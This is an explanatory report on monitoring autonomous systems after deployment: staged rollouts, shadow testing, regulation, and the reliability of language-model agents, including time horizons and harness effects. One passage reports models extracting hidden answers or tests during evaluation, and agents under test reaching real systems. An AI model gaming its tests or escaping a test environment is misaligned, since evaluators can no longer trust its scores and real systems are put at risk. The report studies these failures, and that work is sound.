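A company can limit the harm from an undetected fault in new software by releasing it in stages. Suppose a new version makes a robot enter the road by mistake once in 5,000 trips, and a fleet of 1,000 robots makes 10,000 trips a day. If the company updates every robot at once and takes a week to react, it should expect 14 such mistakes, compared with 0.14 if it updates only 10 robots for the first week.

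That first stage also has only a 13% chance of revealing the fault. A second stage with 100 robots for a week has a 75% chance, so there is still about a one in five chance that the fault reaches the whole fleet undetected. The early stages mainly catch common faults, and only those that can occur under the conditions at the time. For example, a robotaxi company that tried out new software only during the summer holidays would learn little about how it behaves around school buses.

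*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends in-service monitoring to detect early when a system responds differently from the one that passed its assessment, including after an over-the-air update. Companies can look for some of these differences before new software controls a vehicle by running a silent trial, often called shadow mode. The new version runs on the vehicle and receives the same sensor data as the current one, but only the current one controls the vehicle. Engineers then examine the moments when the two disagree.

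For example, the current version might wait at a stopped school bus while the new one proposes to drive on. This would expose Waymo's 2025 fault without endangering a child, provided somebody noticed that disagreement among thousands of harmless ones. But the trial can't show what would happen if the new version acted on its proposal. If the new version proposes to cross a road and the current one keeps the robot on the pavement, the trial doesn't test how the new version would respond to a van arriving three seconds later. Engineers have to test that in simulation or on a test track.

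Regression testing repeats old tests on new software to check that it can still do what the previous version could. Engineers should add a test after each incident and compare the results one scenario at a time. If the old version passes 1,980 of 2,000 scenarios and the new one passes 1,985, the new version may have fixed 15 failures and introduced 10 others. One of the new failures could be more dangerous than all 15 of the old ones. Engineers who repeatedly tune software against the same tests may also fit it to those particular scenarios, so another team should keep some tests hidden from them.

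### Incident reviews that change the model

After an incident, engineers can usually find a line of code or a training example to correct. In a good review, they also correct their model of the system, meaning the list of hazards, the diagram of who controls what, and the assumptions behind the safety case.

For the delivery robot, correcting the code could mean teaching it to climb the new kerbs. Correcting the model means recording that the city can change its streets without telling the company. The company would then have reason to subscribe to roadworks notices, track how often measured kerb heights differ from the map, and check which other claims depend on the map being current. Unlike the code correction, which helps with this kind of kerb, the model correction may also help when the city moves a tram stop.

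Leveson's *Managing Operational Risk through an Assumption-Based Leading Safety Indicators Program* describes a method for monitoring the assumptions that engineers made about how accidents could happen and how the design would prevent them. A leading indicator is a warning sign that one of these assumptions is false or becoming weaker. Unlike a count of past accidents, it can change before anything has gone wrong.

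Bloomfield and colleagues recommend reviewing the security-related hazard analysis periodically during operation, and also whenever a safety-related component changes or new information about threats appears. Without the periodic review, a company with no recent incidents or updates would have no reason to revisit the analysis.

### Causing failures on purpose

Operators of large internet services sometimes test their assumptions by causing failures while customers are using the service. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, described the method in *Fault Injection in Production* (2012). Engineers imagine a harmful event, build safeguards to keep it from affecting customers, then cause it in the live service to see whether the safeguards work.

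The robot company could do this with the two servers that pass requests to its help desk. On a quiet morning, with engineers ready to reverse the change, it switches off the first server. The second should take over within seconds. If the second turns out to need a password stored on the first, the company finds out while the help desk has plenty of spare capacity. A test copy of the service might not have revealed the problem, because such copies often differ from the real service in small ways.

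*Resilience Engineering* (Robbins, Krishnan and colleagues, 2012) is a discussion among engineers who had run such exercises at companies including Amazon and Google. They describe how the exercises expose hidden faults and give staff practice. Their accounts are good evidence that the exercises find real problems, since a fault that appears in an exercise already existed. The accounts are weaker evidence that the exercises reduce outages overall, because nobody compared these companies with similar ones that ran no exercises.

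The method suits internet services because a small failure there does little harm. If a service handles 600,000 requests an hour and engineers disturb 1% of them for five minutes, they affect 500 requests, and most users can try again. Disabling a car's brakes in traffic could cause a crash that can't be undone, and the people nearby haven't agreed to take part in the test. The same objection applies to disabling a control system on an aircraft full of passengers.

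Vehicle companies can still cause faults deliberately when the vehicle is in a neutral state. They can disconnect ten robots that are waiting on a wide pavement, cut off half the help desk's screens, or send the help desk a burst of artificial requests. They should test faults in moving vehicles in simulators and on closed tracks. This leaves a gap, because engineers can't responsibly create the most dangerous combination, a fault in a moving vehicle among ordinary road users.

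### What the law requires after approval

A company's own monitoring is partly voluntary, but several governments have made some of it a legal duty or are about to. The most detailed new rules are in a UN regulation on automated driving, whose text the responsible UN forum adopted in June 2026. It uses type approval, which means a national authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life cycle and must continuously monitor and report real-world performance, according to UN News (2026). *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Connected Automated Driving's summary of a parallel text, also lists a safety case and reports of "critical and significant occurrences". In GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a Japanese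 official who co-chaired the drafting group explains that the two texts rely more on these measures than on tests with fixed pass marks.

The regulation can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, and it takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. A country that objects doesn't have to apply it.

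Officials were already discussing gaps in the text that autumn. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British paper that found requirements with no matching provision for assessing them. Another British paper raised the possibility of rules for what a car must do when the remote support it expects doesn't arrive, as happened during the San Francisco power cut. The Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage changes to their AI, so that authorities would not have to re-approve each model update. That would suit companies that update their software every few weeks, but an audit of the process provides little direct evidence about a particular version.

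The European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, already require a safety management system and reports to the authorities on vehicles in use. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

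*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists the EU AI Act's post-market monitoring among the rules that shape automated driving. However, Article 2 exempts vehicles covered by the type-approval law from most of the Act's duties. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules, so they may affect cars indirectly.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a named company responsible for ensuring that an authorised vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. Ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish reports. Special inspectors can investigate incidents to find causes without assigning blame, which should make it easier for companies to be open about their mistakes. The government has said it plans to have the full system working in the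 second half of 2027, so in late 2026 most of these powers had yet to be used on a commercial service.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they have no federal approval to renew. A manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, provide a free repair and report on its progress. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the repair before the manufacturer installs it. A standing order also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. The US can take up the parallel UN text or decline it in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026). In the meantime, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and accepting public comments until July 2027.

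For the water claim, what counts as "renewed approval" depends on the country. Under type approval, the company would notify the authority of the changed software, and the authority could ask for more tests. In the US, the company would file a recall and decide when the repair was good enough, unless NHTSA investigated or a state with its own permit system intervened.

### Does monitoring learn only after harm?

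Crash reports and recalls usually come after something has gone wrong, so a critic can reasonably say that a company that relies on them is using the public to find its faults. The usual reply is that near misses give a warning before anyone is hurt, and a European Commission paper from October 2026 offers some evidence for this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers tested simple indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American dataset of recorded driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it rates a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. The time left before a collision scored 0.832.

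This is less impressive when normal driving is far more common than crashes. If the indicator's values for crashes and for normal driving follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of normal driving catches only about half of the crashes. SHRP2 studied human drivers, and an automated car may crash in other ways. Above all, distinguishing crashes from normal driving doesn't show that a fleet with more near misses this month will have more crashes next month. Researchers could test that by comparing near misses and later crashes across many cities and software versions.

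For some faults, though, a near-miss indicator should work well. In the water example, suppose the stopping distances in the 600 test runs followed a bell curve with a mean of 12 metres and a standard deviation of 3. About 1% of stops would be short, leaving less than 5 metres. If dirt on the sensors then reduced the mean to 8 metres, 16% of stops would be short and about 0.4% of cars would reach the water. Over the next 50 encounters, there would be a 99% chance of at least three short stops, enough to meet the trigger, and a 17% chance of at least one car entering the water. If the sensors had not changed, the trigger would give a false alarm in only about 1% of such periods.

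The calculation works because the fault develops gradually and the car still detects the water. A car that mistakes deep water for dry road doesn't stop, so it records no short stops, and its log shows uneventful trips until it drives into water that is too deep. The kind of indicator Leveson describes can help here, because comparing the car's routes with street closures tests the assumption about the sensors without relying on them.

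The choice of reportable events affects how early regulators hear of a problem. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, supports the parallel UN text overall but objects that the text's reporting thresholds are too broad. It argues that a person who gets a bandage from a pharmacy might count as needing "medical attention", and that a car with a damaged sensor might need towing after a trivial bump. These examples are fair, and regulators who receive too many trivial reports may overlook a serious one. But the Alliance wants thresholds that match the existing US order, which concerns crashes and so would not have covered the Waymo cars that entered construction zones in Phoenix.

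Some hazards give no usable warning. A company may first learn that its cars can't recognise a particular kind of flood when one of them ends up in a creek. Beforehand, it can only limit how many cars use roads that might flood, how fast they drive there and how many passengers they carry.

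## Do the same problems affect AI agents built on language models?

Some autonomous systems act only on software. A language-model agent is an AI model that produces text and acts through software tools over many steps, for example by searching a database, sending an email or running code. Suppose the robot company uses one to handle failed deliveries. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks where the robot is, then books a new trip or issues a refund.

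A program called a harness connects the model to its tools. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The cycle repeats until the job is finished, so a mistake at one step usually becomes part of the input to later steps.

### Prompts, tools, permissions, other agents and updates

The delivery robot's operating conditions include rain and kerbs. The office agent's conditions are mostly text and software, and people outside its development team control many of them.

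| Condition | A possible change | A possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (the instructions and messages the model receives) | A customer writes "the bread never came" instead of "refund my order" | The agent records a complaint and pays nothing |
| Tools | The order database starts to put the day before the month | The agent books a trip for the wrong date |
| Permissions | A manager lets the agent send refunds without approval | A mistake that used to produce a draft now sends money |
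| Other agents | A second agent starts to cancel duplicate orders | It cancels the replacement trips |
| Model updates | The supplier retires the model | The same prompt leads to different actions |

Model updates can arrive quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. One of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, rejects any request that forces it to use a particular tool. If the robot company's harness forces a database check before every refund, the harness will get an error message after the company switches to this model. Engineers would notice that at once, but a change in how the new model interprets complaints would produce no error message. The company can put off these problems by keeping its current model until the supplier retires it.

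### One hundred steps at 99%

Long jobs give an agent many chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a job of 100 steps succeeds with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

If the agent catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired error, and the chance of completing a 100-step job rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that a single unrepaired error ruins the job.

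The results are very different when errors cluster. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine jobs in ten but gets 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, perhaps because it misreads the customer's language. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of jobs now succeed without repairs. Repairing nine in ten errors raises this only to 94%. The agent may also catch fewer errors on the difficult jobs, since the model that misread the message also checks the work.

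Whether one error ruins everything depends on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tested nine models on tasks of different lengths and found that success fell with length whenever the task was not trivial for the model. Among three families of controlled tasks, success fell most steeply in the one where a single wrong early edit spoils every later step. In another family, the strongest models declined much less. Task structure seemed to matter almost as much as choice of model.

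A larger experiment, *Beyond pass@1* (2026), tested ten models over 23,392 attempts. The average success rate on a single attempt fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 52.1% on very long ones. Three models still succeeded on at least 79.8% of the very long tasks, while the weakest model's rate fell from 53.5% to 8.1%. Scores for extracting structured data hardly changed with task length, so a task can take a person a long time without being hard for an agent.

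### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

The best-known measure of how agents cope with longer tasks is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length at which an agent is expected to succeed at a given rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent takes or how long it can run unattended.

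Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours. A manager who reads only the 50% figure will greatly overestimate how long a job the agent can do dependably.

The gap would be smaller if the agent were equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would then imply an 80% horizon of 16 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 5.2 hours. The measured 80% horizon is shorter, which suggests that tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. METR found this with GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the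 rest. With enough attempts, it would therefore succeed at least once on about two-thirds of the tasks.

An agent that sends refunds without supervision may need to be right 99% of the time. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. A logistic curve through the 16-hour and 3-hour figures would put the 99% horizon at about 4 minutes, while assuming a constant chance of failure would put it at about 14. Both numbers are extrapolations, and they differ enough that the published horizons are a poor guide to high reliability.

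Estimates of the longest horizons are also uncertain. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because the strongest models solve too many of the hardest ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Naam cites a newer estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models, but it comes from extrapolating a general capability index, not from running the models on tasks of that length.

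The tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are too unrealistic to show whether AI could replace large numbers of workers. His objection applies less to the gap between the two horizons, since both are measured on the same tasks.

In records of real work, agents appear to have shorter horizons. According to Naam, agents inside Google handled tasks of about 9 minutes at 80% success, and those at OpenAI handled tasks of about 16 minutes, after he allowed for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times human testers who are new to each project, while someone who knows the work may need as little as a tenth of the time. Even if that accounts for a factor of ten,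 the projections are still three to four times too long, plausibly because real work is messier.

### Repeated attempts and altered conditions

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested repeatability by having 15 models attempt each task five times under the same conditions. There were 165 general assistant tasks, which involved browsing the web and handling files, and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. For models that allowed it, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice.

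They scored consistency by taking the share p of successful attempts at each task and averaging (2p − 1)² across tasks. A task with five successes in five attempts scores 1, one with four scores 0.36, and one with three scores 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

Consistency was low across all the models. Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, which hardly improved on the general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between attempts.

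They also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, made tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and formats that the tools used. Many models had trouble with the reworded instructions, although the newest generally did somewhat better. Most models did almost as well with the tool failures and new formats as under the original conditions.

Some apparent unreliability comes from the tests themselves. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. When an answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. The study also used only one harness for each benchmark, and another harness might have given different results.

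### Two scores on the same day

The effect of the harness was especially large on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple computer games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by the benchmark's organiser, ARC Prize, reports two results for the same model, both published on the same day in September 2026.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's memory features |
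|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 34 points higher in this second harness with no extra reasoning effort than in the standard harness with maximum effort.

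OpenAI had already tried similar features on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that they raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to interpret the game again on every move.

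OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the 99.9% score. News coverage compared it with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the 7.8% came from the standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

Both of Astra's scores are correct, but for different systems. Under Alderson and Doyle's definition of robustness, the system would have to include the harness as well as the model. A company that uses the model with OpenAI's memory features should give more weight to the higher score, while the lower one is better for comparing models from different suppliers. If the company switches off one of those features to save money, it should repeat its tests, just as it would after changing the model.

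Agents can also exploit faults in the test environment. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer, or included code in its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. The model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated these attempts. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions hacking incidents from 2026. In some of them, agents under test reached real systems because the testers had wrongly assumed the test environment would contain them.

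### Woods on coordination among agents

The tests described so far mostly involve one agent at a time. In the December 2025 talk *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*, Woods (2025) argued that such tests miss the main difficulty. Modern systems have many layers and depend on each other, so when something goes wrong, people and machines have to coordinate their responses. As people give software agents more authority, a failure to coordinate can do more harm.

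Suppose the robot company has one agent that cancels trips through blocked crossings and another that rebooks cancelled trips. On the day the new kerbs appear, the first agent cancels 100 trips. The second rebooks them all on the same routes, and the first cancels them again. If each round takes six minutes, the two agents make 1,000 useless bookings an hour. Each agent logs every step as a success, and testing either agent alone would not have revealed the loop.

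Woods pointed to the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025, in which a breakdown in one layer of shared infrastructure disabled many apparently unrelated services. He also drew on a 2025 re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. They found that one automated system can hide another's misbehaviour, or compensate for it until the aircraft is in an unusual state from which the crew struggles to recover. Connections between systems can also defeat backups that were supposed to be separate. Flight crews often resolved such problems by changing which automated systems were active, but they had little help keeping track of those systems.

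Woods proposed five lines of work:

1. Study how automation helped or hindered people as past incidents developed.
2. Give people better ways to change which agents are active, and what each may do, as conditions change.
3. Show people what each agent is about to do next.
4. Track each unit's remaining capacity for manoeuvre, so that it can adapt before saturation.
5. Test how well people and agents coordinate when an event disrupts work already under way.

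At the robot company, the third of these might be a screen listing the next bookings and cancellations, which could let a supervisor spot the loop within two rounds. Woods acknowledged that such displays exist only as custom-built examples and that there are no tools for them that work at scale.

His evidence comes mostly from aircraft and cloud services, so it doesn't show how often language-model agents fail to coordinate. These agents might coordinate better than older automation because they can exchange messages in ordinary language. The rebooking agent could ask why the trips keep disappearing, if the company has given it a way to contact the other agent. METR's time horizons can't settle the question because none of METR's original tasks involved interacting with other agents, as METR acknowledges in a passage Witkin quotes.

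### Could general models adapt better than earlier automation?

Much of the evidence on brittle automation comes from machines that could not detect that their model of the world was wrong. General language models may be less brittle. If somebody renames the "date" field in the order database to "delivery_day", a conventional program that looks for "date" will probably stop, but a language model can infer what the new name means and carry on. Rabanser and colleagues' results with altered formats and failing tools support this.

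Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence, because the games were unfamiliar. With OpenAI's memory features, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. In a third harness, which let it run its own code, it wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened in one maze game, as a delivery robot might do at a repainted kerb. But ARC Prize points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

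Agents have done worse on work without a clear right answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new capability tests for METR. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

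These results concern the quality of the work more than what happens when conditions change, so they don't refute the case for better adaptation. The tests with altered formats and failing tools and the stress measure for household-task agents assessed robustness to disturbances that the researchers had chosen. An agent that handles a renamed field may still do the wrong thing when the company changes its refund policy without telling it.

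The agent should report each guess it makes about a renamed field, just as a robot should report a detour. Otherwise the staff may not learn that a field was renamed until the agent guesses wrong and refunds the wrong customers.

A report is most useful when the agent can also tell which of its guesses are doubtful. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models estimate their average success rate better than older ones. On the general assistant tasks, however, newer models were not noticeably better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its jobs and reports 90% confidence every time is right about its average, but the robot company can't use those reports to decide which refunds a person should check.
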